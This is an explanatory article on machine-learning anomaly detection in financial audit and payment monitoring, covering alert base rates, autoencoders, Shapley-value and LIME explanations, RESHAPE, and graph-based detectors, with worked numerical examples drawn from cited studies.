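# Explaining Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection in Financial Audit and Risk Control

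## What do anomaly detectors do in audits and risk control, and why must they give reasons?

Anomaly detection is the search for records, or groups of records, that depart from the patterns in the rest of a data set. An anomaly may be fraud, a mistake or something harmless. In finance, anomaly detection has two main uses. Auditors, who check a company's accounts independently of its managers, search the books for entries that may hide an error or a fraud. Banks and payment companies search the stream of payments for theft and money laundering. In both settings, a program scores the records and a person reviews those with the highest scores. An anomaly that the system passes on for review is called an alert, or flag.

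A journal entry records one booking in a company's ledger, with its accounts, amount, user, date and text. A rent payment, for example, appears as an entry that adds €2,000 to the rent account and takes €2,000 off the bank account. Auditors must test journal entries in every audit, even when they think the managers are honest, because managers can override the company's controls. This requirement is in *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board that covers financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. One client's ledger for one year holds thousands to hundreds of thousands of postings (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, 2026), and an audit team can read only a few of them closely.

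Throughout the year, a bank's monitoring system compares payments with known patterns of crime, or with the customer's own past behaviour, and raises alerts. According to a paper on the website of Swift, the interbank messaging network, an investigator then discards each alert, refers it to the team that examines customers, or reports it to the national financial intelligence unit, which passes such reports to law enforcement.

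### Rules, classifiers and unsupervised detectors

Traditional anomaly detection uses fixed rules. An expert writes a condition, and the system flags every record that meets it. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) tested four rules for journal entries, which flagged the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, entries booked ten or more days late, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours. The test data were 51,076 synthetic entries from a fictional garden-tool trader, including 573 planted anomalies. The rules flagged all 573. This was guaranteed, because the researchers had planted the anomalies among the entries the rules would flag. The rules also flagged 10,019 ordinary entries. A rule explains its own flags, because an auditor can see which condition the entry met. But someone has to anticipate the fraud, and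 a fraudster who knows the rule can avoid triggering it.

A supervised classifier learns from past records labelled, for example, "fraud" or "legitimate", and estimates which label fits a new record. Banks can build these classifiers because their investigators' past decisions supply the labels. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of anti-money-laundering technology, cites a model at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Auditors can seldom build such classifiers because misstatements are rare and few are labelled.

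An unsupervised detector learns the usual patterns in a ledger without labels and scores each record by how far it departs from them, so it can flag a scheme that nobody has described. It is less able to detect wrongdoing that has become routine. *AI in audit* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, illustrates this with a worked example of a journal-testing tool. If staff consistently post to unusual accounts, the model may not flag those postings, so the hypothetical audit firm in the example runs rules alongside it.

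The garden-tool experiment gives some support to that choice. Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random and scores each entry by how quickly the splits isolate it, found 554 of the 573 anomalies by itself. With the rule results as extra inputs, it found all 573 and raised 1,881 false alerts, compared with 10,019 from the rules.

### How an autoencoder scores an entry

Many newer detectors for ledgers use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to journal entries in two real ledgers from SAP business software.

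They first used one-hot encoding to turn each entry into a row of zeros and ones, with one position for every value a field can take, such as each account or currency. The two ledgers needed 401 and 576 positions. The first half of the network compresses the row through narrower and narrower layers to three numbers, and the second half expands them back to the original length. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt rows match the originals as closely as possible across the whole ledger. Three numbers cannot store every detail, so the network keeps patterns that help rebuild most entries, such as which document type usually goes with which account.

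After training, the researchers compared each entry with its rebuilt version. The gap is the reconstruction error:

E = (1/k) · Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here k is the number of positions, xⱼ is the original value at position j, and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value. If an entry combines the rent account with a tax code that never otherwise appears with rent, the network tends to rebuild it with the usual code. For example, the value for the entry's actual code might change from 1 to 0.1, and the value for the usual code from 0 to 0.9. Each of these positions then adds 0.81 to the sum, while the sum for an ordinary rent payment is close to zero.

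Schreyer and colleagues distinguished two kinds of anomaly. A global anomaly contains a value that is rare or new in itself, such as a posting to an account that nobody has used before. A local anomaly is an unusual combination of ordinary values. For example, if a company regularly invoices some customers in euros and others in Swiss francs, a franc invoice to a customer who has always paid in euros is a local anomaly. Auditors told the researchers that global anomalies more often point to error. Local anomalies carry more fraud risk, because a person who wants to hide an entry makes it look like normal ones. Traditional audit rules mostly catch global anomalies, including many reversals and year-end adjustments that are rare but innocent.

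To measure detection, the team planted 95 anomalies in a ledger of 307,457 lines and 100 in one of 172,990. The deepest network caught them all while flagging 482 lines in the first ledger and 1,080 in the second, so roughly one flag in five in the first and one in eleven in the second was a planted anomaly. A network with a single hidden layer had to flag 19,233 lines of the first ledger to catch all 95. These were good results for 2017, but the researchers knew which entries were planted and concentrated on models that found every one, which no auditor can do. Some of the other flags were also useful, including postings to the wrong account and entries with no currency, a sign of weak controls.

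### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. If 100 entries in a ledger of 1,000,000 are wrong, a detector that catches 90% of the wrong entries and mistakenly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. About one alert in 112 is real.

Catching more of the wrong entries would hardly help. Even if a detector caught all 100, only 1% of its alerts would be real. The share of real alerts depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one ordinary entry in 11,000, for half the alerts to be real.

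*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert in its workload estimates. At that rate, reviewing the 10,089 alerts takes more than 3,300 hours, about two years of work for one person. Only 90 of them matter, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99 times in 100. After some weeks of harmless alerts, the temptation to do so must be considerable. The 90 arrive in the same queue as the rest, with the same kind of score.

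The example's fraud rate of 0.01% is realistic. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives a rate of about 0.014% to 0.016% for card payments in 2024. For credit transfers the rate is 0.002% to 0.003%, and at the lower figure only about one in 550 of the same detector's alerts would be real fraud.

Banks report better yields than that, but they are still poor. The paper on Swift's website gives false-alert rates of about 70% to 95%, with 2% to 10% of alerts ending in a report to the authorities. Narrower systems can do far better. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money, that raised the yield of its alerts from 61% to over 89% in live use.

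A detector's test results can be misleading if suspicious accounts are more common in the test data than in practice. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports results for a model tested on synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. The model caught 60% of the suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, so half of its alerts were genuine. If only one account in 10,000 were suspicious, the same rates would mean that only about one alert in 2,500 was genuine.

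### What detectors find within a review budget

An auditor reads only the top of the list, so the useful measure is what the top contains. Gronewald and colleagues designed their comparison around this. They took four real client ledgers from DATEV, a German supplier of accounting software, and altered 1.5% of the postings in each. The alterations were of five types: an extreme amount, an extreme payment period, an account never used before, a contra account (the account on the other side of the booking) never used before, and a pair of accounts never combined before. They also included a public synthetic ledger with 850 anomalies of eight types. They ran nine unsupervised detectors with settings fixed in advance, since an auditor has no labels to tune them with, and used a supervised classifier with access to the labels as a reference.

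For five of the nine detectors and the reference, the table shows how many planted anomalies were among the first 100 items reviewed. Where results varied between repeated runs, the count is an average. Items are postings in the client ledgers and whole entries in the public ledger.

| Detector | Client, 3,461 postings | Client, 5,080 | Client, 17,505 | Client, 279,975 | Public, 102,429 entries |
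|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (distance to the fifth most similar record) | 40 | 29 | 42 | 34 | 17 |
| Principal component analysis (linear compression) | 32 | 15 | 22 | 98 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | 38 | 22 | 23 | 98 | 2 |
| Autoencoder with embeddings (learned lists of numbers for accounts and other codes) | 12 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 40 |
| Isolation Forest | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Supervised reference | 40 | 56 | 97 | 99 | 83 |
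| *Anomalies planted in total* | 52 | 76 | 263 | 4,200 | 850 |

Reading entries at random would turn up one or two anomalies per hundred, so several of these detectors are a real help. No detector is best on every dataset. Isolation Forest did well on the garden-tool data but is close to useless on three of the client ledgers.

The detectors that scored 98 in the largest ledger did so almost entirely by finding one type of anomaly. On average, at least 95.8 of those 98 hits were postings to an account never used before. This happened because one-hot encoding gives a new account its own column, which only a single posting uses, and the network cannot rebuild that column from anything it has learned. The researchers encoded contra accounts mainly by frequency, so new ones got no such column, and the detectors missed nearly all of them.

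The researchers devised a measure called fair-share type recall to expose this lopsidedness. With 100 reviews and five plentiful types, each type's fair share is 20. The measure counts up to 20 hits for each type, divides by 20 and averages over the types, so a list with 100 hits of one type scores 0.2. On the largest ledger, the three detectors with 98 hits scored at most 0.226. The nearest-neighbour detector, with 34 hits, scored between 0.284 and 0.344. Using this measure instead of total hits changed the leading detector on three of the four client ledgers.

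The detectors failed differently on the public ledger. For five of them, including the plain autoencoder, 96 to 99 of the top 100 entries were legitimate bookings to rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities. The models also missed almost all of one type of planted anomaly, payments whose reference pointed to an unrelated transaction. The first of these appeared at rank 4,641 for the nearest-neighbour detector, and the supervised reference had none in its top 1,000 entries. Every model scored one row at a time, but the evidence was in the link between two entries.

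On the public ledger, feeding a simulated auditor's labels back into a model raised the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40 to 68.3, but the number of anomaly types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

I expect a working auditor's hit rate to be lower than most of these figures, because 1.5% is 150 times the error rate in the worked example above. However, the client ledgers may contain real anomalies that the researchers counted as false alerts, which would make the reported hit rates too low. Planted anomalies may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. The public ledger comes from the first author's own group.

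### What the reasons are for

If each of those 98 hits had come with its reason, "account never used before", the auditor would have noticed within minutes that the list covered only one risk. The reasons would also have let the auditor quickly clear the rent and wages entries as a group.

Reasons are most immediately useful for choosing what to check. The firm in the FRC's example wants its tool to show which features of a transaction contributed most to the flag, so that the team can design a check to match. If the amount is odd, the auditor can check the invoice, and if the user is odd, the auditor can check who had access. Reasons also make a long list of flagged items manageable. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) accepts that auditors may test a sample of the flagged items if it gives a reasonable basis for conclusions about all of them, and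 suggests sorting mixed items into groups of similar ones. It rules out adjusting the tool merely to reduce the work. A team with 10,000 alerts therefore cannot lower the tool's sensitivity just to shorten the list. It has to sort the alerts, and a score without reasons gives it little basis for doing so.

Reasons can also uncover faults in the model or its data. In the FRC's example, the tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time. The team checks the values and finds they are correct. It then suspects the other journals with the same description, which the tool had not flagged, and finds that someone recorded their descriptions wrongly, although the transactions are genuine.

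Auditors and banks also need reasons because they may have to explain their decisions later. Auditors have to document why they examined some entries and not others, and a customer may ask why the bank stopped a transfer. An anomaly score such as 0.97 does not explain these decisions to an inspector or a customer.

Most systems explain a flag by feature attribution, which assigns each model input a share of a single output. These shares are often Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a total among contributors. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a tool attributes a flag to the posting time, 23:40, when the score actually came from a rare tax code. Most auditors would find that explanation convincing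 and ask about the late hour instead of the tax code.

Trust is what a person says or feels about a system, and reliance is whether they act on its output. An auditor may express great confidence in a tool and still recheck everything by hand. A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for the task.

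## How does feature attribution explain a flagged record?

Suppose a detector gives a journal entry an anomaly score of 0.90, while the average entry in the same ledger scores 0.10. The detector has three inputs: the account, the user who posted the entry and the posting time. Feature attribution divides the 0.80 difference among these inputs.

Feature attribution usually divides a model's output among the features using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a sum that players win together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a family of explanation methods on this rule and named it SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

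### Leaving a feature out

SHAP methods estimate how much each feature of a flagged record, such as the user who posted an entry, contributes to the model's score by comparing scores with and without that feature. But an entry always has a user, and most models cannot score a record with a missing value, so SHAP methods fill the gap with values from background data, a sample of other records.

To score the entry with only its account known, the program keeps account A and copies the user and posting time from a background entry. It scores this hybrid, does the same with every other background entry, and takes the average. With 500 background entries, this takes 500 runs of the model. When no feature is known, the hybrids are the background entries themselves, so the starting value of 0.10 is their average score.

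For this entry, the averages are:

| Features known | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.10 |
| U | 0.10 |
| T | 0.20 |
| A and U | 0.70 |
| A and T | 0.20 |
| U and T | 0.20 |
| A, U and T | 0.90 |

The score stays at 0.10 when only the account or only the user is known, so neither is unusual by itself. Together they raise it to 0.70. Perhaps this user has never posted to this account, although many colleagues do and the user posts to many other accounts. The posting time is slightly unusual by itself.

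### Dividing the score

The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins S, and the first bracket is the weight of that change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weight by imagining that the features arrive one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i, so the Shapley value is the average change in the score when i arrives.

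For account A, the possible sets are the empty set, {U}, {T} and {U, T}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

φ_A = 1/3 · (0.10 − 0.10) + 1/6 · (0.70 − 0.10) + 1/6 · (0.20 − 0.20) + 1/3 · (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.333

Listing all six orders of arrival gives the same answer and shows where it comes from:

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from U | Change from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, U, T | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
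| A, T, U | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| U, A, T | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| U, T, A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| T, A, U | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| T, U, A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| *Average* | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

Each row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too. Shapley proved that averaging this way is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Features that always make the same difference, as A and U do here, must get equal shares. A feature that never changes the score must get a share of zero. And if a score is the sum of two parts, a feature's share of the whole must be the sum of its shares of the parts.

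An auditor who reads "account 0.333, user 0.333, time 0.133" will probably look into the account, then the user, and find nothing wrong with either. The entry is odd because this user posted to this account, and a list of separate features doesn't show that combination. The pair adds 0.60 that neither feature adds alone, and the Shapley rule gives half to each. The other 0.033 in each share is a third of the 0.10 that appears only when all three features are present. Sarpong and Commey give a simpler example, a model that multiplies two inputs. With both inputs at 1 and a reference point of 0, each input gets a share of one half, although neither has any effect without the other.

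This matters in auditing because the auditors in Schreyer and colleagues' study linked fraud to local anomalies, which are unusual combinations of feature values. For a global anomaly, such as a posting to a brand-new account, a single feature is the reason, and the attribution is correct.

Some methods give pairs of attributes their own shares. The Shapley-Taylor interaction index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, would give the pair of A and U 0.633 of the 0.80, T alone 0.10, and each of the other two pairs 0.033. An auditor could act on that immediately, but the list grows quickly, since an entry with nine attributes has 36 pairs.

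### Filling the gap when features depend on each other

Copying values from random background entries treats the features as independent, but in a ledger they depend on each other. If the program keeps the rent account and copies in tax codes from wage and sales entries, many of the hybrid entries will pair rent with a code that never goes with it. The average then includes the detector's scores for entries that no bookkeeper would create.

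A feature's absence can also be simulated by averaging only over background entries that share the known values, such as other rent entries. This conditional version is hard to estimate because few background entries, or none, may share a given account, user and time. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way, then assumed that features are independent to make the values easier to estimate. Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional version agrees with averaging over all background entries only when the features are independent. Copying every missing value from one fixed reference record takes less computation than either kind of averaging.

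Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, argued that assuming independent features is especially problematic for detectors that use reconstruction errors, because these detectors rely on dependence between features. Takeishi avoided the assumption by using the probabilistic version of principal component analysis, under which a formula gives the exact distribution of the missing features given the known ones.

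The test data were specifications of cars sold in 2004, with 11 features per car. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one value with the highest value of that feature in the test set and checked which feature was identified as the cause of the anomaly. When the altered feature was a car's weight, for example, engine size had the largest reconstruction error. Across the trials, Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than the raw errors did.

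*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) defines a feature's absence differently. It gives the missing features whatever nearby values make the anomaly score lowest, instead of averaging over other records. For a flagged entry, removing the user then means substituting one who would have made the entry look normal, which is close to the question an auditor would ask.

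No reference point is obviously right for explaining why a payment was flagged as fraud. Explanations of image classifiers often use an all-black picture as the reference, but *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that a payment has no such neutral point. The choice of reference can change how the reasons for a flag are ranked. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) also finds, for pairs of sensors, that Shapley values can point to the wrong source when the data are dependent.

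### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME

Three features make eight sets, but 20 features make 1,048,576. With 500 background entries, an exact calculation for one flagged entry would take more than 500 million model runs, so practical methods use shortcuts.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model because it needs only the model's scores. It samples sets of features, scores the entry for each set, and fits a simple formula in which the score is the starting value plus the shares of the features present. The fit gives most weight to sets that contain almost no features or almost all of them, since those show most clearly what a feature does by itself or on top of everything else. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the right weights, fitting all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values, so fitting only a sample gives an estimate of them.

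In the example, the six sets between "none" and "all" have equal weight, and the fit gives 0.333, 0.333 and 0.133. The fitted formula also shows the problem with pairs. When only account A is known, it gives a score of 0.10 + 0.333 = 0.433, but the detector's actual average is 0.10.

TreeSHAP applies to models made of decision trees, which include many fraud classifiers. A record takes one branch at each split, so TreeSHAP can calculate what proportion of all possible feature sets would send the record to each end point without listing the sets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed that the number of steps grows with the number of trees times the number of end points per tree times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 end points each and a depth of six, that is on the order of 230,000 steps. TreeSHAP offers two definitions of an absent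 feature and gives exact results for either, but Sarpong and Commey warn that the two give different shares when features are correlated.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a flagged record with a simple linear model rather than Shapley values. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It creates thousands of altered copies of the record, scores them with the complex model, and fits the linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model keeps only a handful of features, and their coefficients are the explanation. It approximates the complex model's behavior near this one record and may be wrong elsewhere.

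Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the complex model bends sharply even close to the record, no linear model will describe it well. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user. LIME's shares also do not necessarily add up to the score. On card-payment data with many categorical fields, such as card type and email domain, Psychoula and colleagues found large gaps between the model's output and LIME's approximation of it.

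LIME was faster than SHAP when Psychoula and colleagues timed both on a single transaction with 24 features. LIME took between four and six seconds for each of the six supervised models. SHAP took 9.3 seconds for an autoencoder with 600 background records and 73.9 seconds with 4,000. For Isolation Forest, SHAP took 39 and 319 seconds respectively.

Explaining the 10,089 alerts in the earlier example would take about 26 hours at 9.3 seconds each, or more than eight days with the larger background set. An audit team can run the calculation with the smaller set over a weekend. Nine seconds is too long for a shop customer waiting for a card payment, so a payment company would have to explain such alerts after the decision or use a faster method. Psychoula and colleagues chose SHAP with 600 background records as the best compromise.

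### Why autoencoders need adapted methods

All these methods explain a single number. A fraud classifier produces one, the estimated probability of fraud, but an autoencoder produces a whole rebuilt record, which one-hot encoding makes very long. *RESHAPE* (Müller, Schreyer and colleagues, 2022) runs tests on a synthetic ledger whose nine attributes become 704 columns. To explain an autoencoder's output, someone therefore has to choose which number the Shapley values should divide.

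In the rent entry with the strange tax code, the columns for the actual code and the usual code each added 0.81 to the squared error.

LossSHAP, Müller and colleagues' name for Takeishi's approach, divides the error of the whole entry among its features, producing one list in which the rent account and the tax code would both rank high. The list does not show that the network failed to rebuild the tax code, or that the rent account was the reason. It may also add little to what the auditor already has. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, tried dividing the total error and found that the features with the highest Shapley values were mostly those with the highest reconstruction errors, which the autoencoder already provides. The two rankings can differ, as in Takeishi's car-weight case, but apparently they often don't.

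Antwarg and colleagues explain each badly rebuilt column separately, a method now known as A-SHAP. It picks the columns that make up most of the error (80% in their displays) and runs KernelSHAP on the rebuilt value of each. Features that pushed the rebuilt value away from the true value contribute to the anomaly, and features that pushed it towards the true value offset it.

One example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The true amount is 1 on the network's scale, but the network rebuilds it as 0.01. The patient's age of 30, lack of other illnesses and previous prescription five days earlier all push the rebuilt amount down, while a recent car accident pushes it up. A reviewer can read this almost as an argument that the amount is too high for a healthy young man with a recent prescription, though the accident may justify it.

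The team also built artificial autoencoders with known relations between the columns, so they knew the right explanation in advance. The method identified the right features for all but 7 of 5,000 anomalies, and for those 7 too once the team enlarged the background set. In a trial at a car manufacturer, staff who check warranty claims received 114 flagged claims with explanations. Four of the staff said in interviews that the displays helped them decide where to look first, especially on complicated claims. The trial had no comparison group, and the staff were not auditors.

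A-SHAP explains each column separately, which is too fine a division for ledger data. It would explain the rent entry's tax code twice, once for the actual code's column and once for the usual code's column, although both errors reflect a single fact. Müller and colleagues designed RESHAPE to explain whole attributes, such as tax code, user or account.

### RESHAPE's three steps and its tests

RESHAPE first adds up the errors of all the columns that belong to each attribute, so the tax code's two errors of 0.81 become one error of 1.62. It then ranks the attributes by error and keeps the highest few. For each of these, it runs SHAP once to divide up that attribute's error. Finally, it separates the attributes that raised the error from those that lowered it, ranks them by the size of their effect, and shows them in a table. For the rent entry, the auditor would see that the tax code was badly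 rebuilt and that the rent account contributed to this.

An entry's error is the sum of its attributes' errors. By the last of Shapley's four conditions, a feature's share in LossSHAP is then the sum of its shares in the separate attribute errors, provided the background data are the same. If the user recorded in an entry makes the tax code harder to rebuild and the cost centre easier, the two effects can cancel in LossSHAP, while RESHAPE shows them separately. RESHAPE still splits a pair's effect between its members within each run. But each row of its table names one attribute and the cells in that row name others, so an auditor can often see how the attributes are related.

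Müller and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets:

- 2.09 million synthetic records of yes/no values, in which logical rules such as AND and OR link some of the columns
- 533,091 synthetic journal entries in the style of SAP software, with 280 planted anomalies
- 238,894 real payments by the city of Philadelphia, with 300 planted anomalies

They checked whether the explanation put a relevant attribute first, how high it ranked the altered attribute, whether correcting the top-ranked attributes lowered the anomaly score, and how much the ranking changed between runs. They also added an irrelevant attribute to see how high it ranked. The table gives some of the results.

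| Method | Relevant attribute ranked first, AND rule (1 is perfect) | Altered attribute near the top, journal entries (higher is better) | Same, city payments | Irrelevant attribute near the top, journal entries (lower is better) | Same, city payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.33 | 4.11 | 5.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| LossSHAP | 0.93 | 5.25 | 6.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| A-SHAP | 1.00 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
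| RESHAPE | 1.00 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

RESHAPE did best overall, but the margins are small compared with the variation. On the city payments, it scored 7.37 with a standard deviation of 2.92, while LossSHAP scored 6.21 with a standard deviation of 2.78. These figures come from only 20 anomalies and five differently initialised networks. LossSHAP was the least affected by the irrelevant attribute.

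A-SHAP did worse than a random order at finding the altered attribute, but this is weak evidence against the method because of how the researchers created the anomalies. They gave each anomaly one attribute with a random value that appears nowhere else in the data. No other attribute can explain such a value, so a method that explains a rebuilt column through the other columns has no useful information. Such values are also easy to find without any Shapley calculation, because an auditor could count how often each value occurs.

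Unusual combinations of values are the harder cases, but the tests that ranked the altered attribute, lowered the anomaly score and compared runs used only anomalies with a single new value. The yes/no dataset does test broken relations, but only very simple ones.

No auditor took part in the evaluation, so it did not test the hope expressed in the paper that attribute-level explanations will increase auditors' trust. Gnoss and colleagues did ask auditors, but the explanations were of a second network trained to reproduce the autoencoder's labels, not of the autoencoder itself.

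### Naming the wrong field and the expected value

Shapley values do not tell an auditor what an entry should have contained. Researchers at the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence addressed this problem for data that financial firms report to the bank. When a report contains an error, the bank's staff need to know which field to ask the firm about. Instead of using Shapley values, *Explaining Anomalies using Denoising Autoencoders for Financial Tabular Data* (Sattarov, Herurkar and Hees, 2023) derives the explanation from the record as rebuilt by the autoencoder.

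In an ordinary autoencoder, one wrong value also distorts the reconstruction of the fields around it, so it can't identify the wrong field precisely enough. A denoising autoencoder is trained to recover original records from damaged copies, so it should leave correct fields alone and replace wrong ones. In the report's illustration, a record shows a bank selling bonds for 9,000, and the network changes only the amount, to 5,000.

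The program turns the gap between a field's reported and rebuilt values into a confidence that the field is wrong. For a categorical field such as currency, the confidence is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the reported value. For a numerical field, it is 1 − e^(−(x − x̂)²), where x is the reported value and x̂ the rebuilt one, both in standard deviations. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.22, one gives 0.63, and two gives 0.98. The reviewer sees these confidences as bars above the record, with the expected values and the five most similar records underneath.

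The method worked well on three public datasets with artificial errors. Sattarov and colleagues measured how well each model's confidences separated wrong fields from correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For categorical fields in a set of credit-card accounts, the denoising autoencoder scored 0.818 and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.350. The ordinary one reached 0.615 when trained on data without errors.

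The fourth dataset, 118,569 records of what investment funds hold, contained real errors and their corrections. Here the denoising autoencoder scored 0.045 for categories and 0.098 for numbers, and the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.010 and 0.040. These scores depend on how rare the errors are, and the bank keeps this dataset's statistics confidential, so 0.045 may be well above chance, but it is far below 0.818. The suggested categories were also further from the true ones than those suggested by principal component analysis. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes firms actually make. The model improved notably when the researchers included real past errors in its training, which a bank with a record of its own corrections could do.

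### From a company's accounts to past audit remarks

Auditors also need reasons for whole companies, where the suspicious record is a set of financial statements and the reason is a few of its figures. Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation*, collected 11,460 annual sets of statements from 2,292 listed Indian companies for 2010 to 2014. They used 42 figures from each set, such as fixed assets and trade payables, and 22 ratios between them.

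Nobody had labelled these statements as honest or misleading, so the researchers took labels from the audit reports. If two language models agreed that at least two sentences in a report were adverse remarks, the statements counted as suspect. The detectors predicted a liability ratio from the company's other figures and each year flagged the 20 companies with the largest prediction errors. The best detector averaged 83% precision over the five years.

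The researchers tried three explanation methods of their own. The first removes one or two figures at a time and checks how much less unusual the company becomes. The second builds an Isolation Forest and examines which figures appear on the paths that separate the company from the rest. The third searches for the pair of conditions that the fewest other companies meet, so it gives a combination of figures rather than a list of Shapley shares. For the company Unimers India, the conditions were total current assets of at most 38.26 and other non-current assets of at least 38.08.

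To check the explanations, the program extracted the figures mentioned in the auditor's adverse remarks. It matched their wording to XBRL, a standard vocabulary for financial reporting, and then to the 42 figures. The Isolation Forest method did best, but only a quarter of the figures it selected appeared in the remarks. The share was 11% for SHAP and LIME.

Even these results overstate how well the explanations work, because they cover only 7 of the 20 companies flagged for 2014. The researchers left out the other 13 because the two language models had agreed on no adverse remark or because none of the five explanation methods had named a correct figure. The detector's precision that year was 95%, so 19 of the 20 companies should have had adverse remarks, and the explanations probably failed for most of the 13. If they failed for 12, the best method's result would fall from 25% to about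 9%.

The comparison is also unfair to SHAP and LIME because the researchers applied them to a separate classifier they had trained on the labels, not to the model that had flagged the companies. For five of the seven companies, SHAP returned the same five figures, all related to profit, tax or shareholders' funds. These figures seem to explain why companies in general get adverse remarks, but they do little to explain why the detector flagged a particular company.

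The last part of the system looks up past adverse remarks about the XBRL categories in the explanation and rewrites them as suggestions. In the worked example, the explanation includes short-term provisions, which are sums set aside for expected costs. The program finds earlier remarks about missing provisions and suggests, "Check if provisions for pending taxes have been made." An auditor can act on this suggestion more easily than on a share of 0.333.

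However, the quality of the suggestion depends on the explanation behind it. The five figures in the example are the same as those listed for a company called La Tim Metal. According to the matching program, that company's auditor had criticised its fixed assets, staff costs and investing cash flows, but all five past remarks in the example are about provisions.

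## How do detectors learn from relations between accounts, and does it help?

Most of the detectors described so far score one record at a time. Suppose eight people each pay 900 to account K, and the next day K pays 7,000 to account L. Payments of 900 and 7,000 are both ordinary, so an autoencoder trained on single payments would probably reconstruct all nine accurately. The structure is less ordinary, because eight unconnected senders pay into one account, which keeps 200 and passes on the rest. A money mule's account can look like this, but so can the account of a parent who collects eight families' shares of a school trip and pays the hotel.

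To show a detector how accounts are related, engineers treat them as a graph, with each account as a point and each payment as a link between two points. They can then compute counts from the graph, take random walks through it, or train a graph neural network on it.

### Counts, walks and message passing

Counting is the simplest method. The program adds columns to K's record, such as "eight distinct payers in two days" and "97% of incoming money paid out again". Any detector can use these columns, and an investigator can understand a Shapley share for "distinct payers". But someone has to think of each count beforehand. L has one payer and one incoming payment, so the same columns show nothing odd about it. To catch L, the program needs another column that counts the accounts that paid L's payer, and the list of possible columns grows with each further step away from the account.

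Random walks produce embeddings without anyone choosing the counts. DeepWalk (2014) starts at an account, moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, and repeats this many times, which gives sequences such as "payer 3, K, L". It treats these sequences as sentences and applies a language-processing technique that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. K, L and the eight payers end up with similar embeddings, so if investigators already know that L is fraudulent, K's similarity to L makes K more suspicious.

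A later method, node2vec (2016), lets the engineer adjust how the walk chooses its next step. A walk that has just moved from payer 1 to K can go back to payer 1, on to one of the seven other payers, or on to L. DeepWalk gives each of these nine steps an 11% chance. In node2vec, a setting p divides the weight of the step back, so p = 4 cuts its chance to 3%. Another setting makes the walk more likely to stay near where it came from or to move further away.

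Each embedding belongs to one account, so a new account has none until the program walks the graph again and retrains. A second group of mules elsewhere in the graph gets unrelated embeddings, even if its accounts are connected in exactly the same way, because no walk links the two groups.

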